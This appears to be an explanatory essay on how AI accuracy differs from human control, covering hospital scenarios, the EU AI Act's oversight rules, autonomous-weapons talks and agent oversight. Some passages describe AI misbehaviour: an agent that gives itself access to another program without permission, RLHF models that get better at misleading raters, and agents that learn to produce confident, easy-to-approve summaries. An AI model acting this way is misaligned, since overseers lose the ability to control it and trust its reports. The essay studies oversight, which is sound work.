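Training shows most clearly that people can make a system more accurate without controlling it. Better labels usually make a model more accurate, but the annotators can't stop the model once it is in use, and may not know what it is for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that even a substantial and deliberate contribution may not give a person control if they aren't in a position to understand what the system can do. In the RLHF experiments, people's ratings shaped a model that was becoming better at misleading them.

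A rise in accuracy after relabelling doesn't show whether anyone at the company that trained the model understands it and is accountable for it, or who that person is.

Accuracy can also rise while reviewers correct fewer mistakes. Suppose a hospital replaces its model with a better one, and its reviewers become less attentive but never spoil a right answer:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
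| Model's own accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| Share of its mistakes that reviewers correct | 50% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 95.5% |
| Answers changed per 1,000 cases | 100 | 5 |

The hospital would see a large improvement, and reviewers would still add to the model's accuracy. But they would already have lost control, and this would show if a faulty update later reduced the model's accuracy to 80%. If they still caught only one mistake in ten, final accuracy would be 82% instead of the 90% they used to achieve.

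Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when people used Gemini's help. People were slightly more accurate overall, but they correctly answered far fewer of the questions that Gemini got wrong. Spatola describes research in which giving people direct answers was associated with more reliance on the assistance over time, and that reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors.

A model can be 99.9% accurate and still miss every case of a dangerous condition that appears in one scan in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of these cases, a hospital would need to test it on about 300 of them without a single miss. Finding that many cases would take about 300,000 scans.

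Accuracy can't be measured in a situation that has never occurred. Whether people control the system in such a situation depends on what they would do, such as withdrawing the model when a new type of scanner arrives. The model's average accuracy on the old scanner is no evidence of whether they would do so.

### Accuracy and control in four hospitals

Four imaginary hospitals show how accuracy and control can come apart. Each has 1,000 liver scans, and 50 of them show a tumour.

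At Northfield, the model finds 48 of the 50 tumours and clears 912 of the 950 healthy scans, so it is 96% accurate. Hospital staff also control it. Radiologists see the scans, have time to check them and can change the report. The head of radiology understands the model's weaknesses and answers for its use. When the hospital bought a new scanner, she suspended the model until her staff had tested it on the new images.

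Southfield's model gets the same results on the same mix of scans, but partly by recognising which scanner took the image, because sicker patients usually go to one particular scanner. Radiologists see only the model's conclusions and sign 100 reports an hour. The hospital and the supplier each assume the other is monitoring the model. The model is accurate but nobody controls it, and its score won't show that it relies on the scanner until the hospital starts sending different patients there.

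Doctors at Eastfield consider a missed tumour much worse than an unnecessary second scan, so they set their model to flag anything suspicious. It finds all 50 tumours but also flags 350 healthy scans, which makes it only 65% accurate. The doctors still control the model despite its low accuracy, because they chose this trade-off, examine every flagged scan and can change the setting whenever they like.

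Westfield's model finds 20 of the tumours and clears 650 healthy scans, so it is only 67% accurate. People don't control it either, because managers require staff to follow its recommendations, the contract doesn't allow the hospital to switch it off, and nobody there knows how it works.

Northfield and Southfield have the same score, while Westfield scores two points higher than Eastfield. Someone who saw only the four accuracy figures couldn't tell which hospitals controlled their models.

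### When the power to override makes results worse

When a model is more accurate than its reviewers, letting them overrule it can reduce accuracy. In the nephrology trial, doctors who could reject GPT-5's suggestions were about 20 points less accurate than GPT-5 alone.

Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer overrules it 60 times, correctly in 15 cases and wrongly in 45. That leaves 950 + 15 − 45 = 920 correct decisions, 30 fewer than the model would have made alone. An organisation might still let reviewers overrule the model for four main reasons.

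One is responsibility, since it is unfair to blame a doctor for a model's wrong diagnosis if the doctor had no power to reject it. But the managers who decided to use the model could be held responsible instead, provided they understood its limits.

People may also disagree about what counts as a good decision. The claim that overriding caused 30 mistakes depends on the reference answers being right. That assumption is reasonable for a tumour confirmed by a tissue sample, but less so for whether an attack would be excessive or whether a defendant should get bail. On such questions, a reviewer who disagrees with the model may be applying different values.

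Conditions can also change. The model was 95% accurate on past cases, but if it suddenly got worse, a reviewer might be valuable. The reviewer would have to notice the change, though, and most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't report that their AI had become less reliable.

Finally, people may have a right to contest decisions about them. Someone refused a loan may have relevant circumstances that the model's inputs didn't include. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but this does little for them if the reviewer can't change the decision.

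These reasons don't all require someone to review every case. Managers can prepare for changed conditions by keeping the power to restrict or suspend the model. A bank can let applicants appeal to a person without having that person reconsider every loan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people don't have to review every action, because limits on what a system may do can keep its activity manageable. Routinely reviewing individual decisions is easiest to justify when each one involves a contested value or when reviewers demonstrably improve the results.

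A more basic objection from critics of human oversight is that a reviewer may have no real control and be there mainly to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's examples, however, blaming the human operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the pilots had to take over suddenly after the autopilot disconnected.

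*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it can make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He proposed that government agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their planned oversight works.

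This objection seriously weakens the argument from responsibility. It is unfair to blame someone who has the formal power to override a system but lacks the information or time to use it. But removing the reviewer doesn't by itself make anyone else responsible. Green's proposal deals with this better by requiring the organisation to show that oversight works before relying on it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

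The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the circumstances, the people who oversee them must be able to:

1. understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
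2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation or stop it.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical characteristics, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

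These rules cover information, authority and the ability to intervene. They don't explicitly require incentives that make reviewers willing to disagree, or enough time for each decision, although "support" could include time. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks give little attention to whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision point.

The Act deals with accuracy separately, in Article 15, so a provider can't meet the oversight requirement just by showing that its system is accurate, or meet the accuracy requirement just by adding a human reviewer.

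Article 14 doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet, so there is no evidence about how well the requirement works in force. It was originally due to apply to most of them in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

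### Where the weapons talks stand

No treaty specifically requires meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

In September 2026, the group of government experts working under the convention agreed that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control. Its report allows people to control a weapon directly or indirectly, through measures taken before or during its use. This is closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view than to Article 36's demand for a human action to start each attack. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the report also sets out "elements for an instrument" that countries could use as a basis for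 negotiations.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations at a conference in Geneva that November, but they didn't succeed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules.

Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used a weaker word. Its president said that the next two years of work would clarify which weapons countries can ban under existing humanitarian law and which they can regulate.

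### Why AI agents are harder to control

AI agents are harder to oversee because they carry out many steps for each request. Developers often respond by having the agent ask the user's permission. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI assuring ChatGPT users that "you're always in control", because the system asks before taking important actions and users can interrupt it. Data & Society replies that users can oversee an agent only if its builders deliberately give them workable ways to do so.

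Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that the design of current agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents produce plans, intermediate results and records of their actions faster than users can examine them.
2. Users have to approve one request after another, so they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.
3. Because the agent does most of the work, users lose the skills and knowledge of the task that they would need to catch its mistakes.
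4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to approve.

The last step is the most worrying, because poor oversight would then produce agents that are harder to oversee. A common measure of success would also become misleading, because if users reject fewer of an agent's actions over time, the agent may have improved or the users may have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same and, like Neely, planting known errors. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve the measurements instead of their oversight.

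Theirs is a position paper with no new experiment. Some of its evidence is developers' accounts of their own experience, and the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether using AI makes experts lose skill. The feedback loop in the last step is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not measured it in deployed agents. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that more capable AI can weaken oversight because people get less practice at the work.

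One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas users have to authorise an agent's actions while a longer plan is under way. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but doubt that these would solve the problem, because a tired reviewer may not read them. They recommend grouping related actions for review, limiting what agents can do without approval, and giving reviewers breaks and regular practice at doing the task themselves.

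*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off-switches and attempts to undo an agent's actions may not work, especially if the actions are irreversible. It adds that oversight can be expensive and remove much of the benefit of having an agent work independently.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Developers could relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Good performance would then be a reason to reduce human involvement, so accuracy may rise as direct control falls. That is reasonable for actions that are easy to undo, but it makes the definition of reliability very important.

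Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in one program. The agent fixes it, but also gives itself access to another program without permission. The agent would pass a test that checks only whether the fault is gone. If the company used that test to decide how much freedom to give the agent, it would reward the agent for exceeding its authority.

The distinction between accuracy and control also matters when a developer decides whether to release a model. If the model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, control has failed, even if it completes its tasks correctly. The developer can still control the model's release by withholding it.
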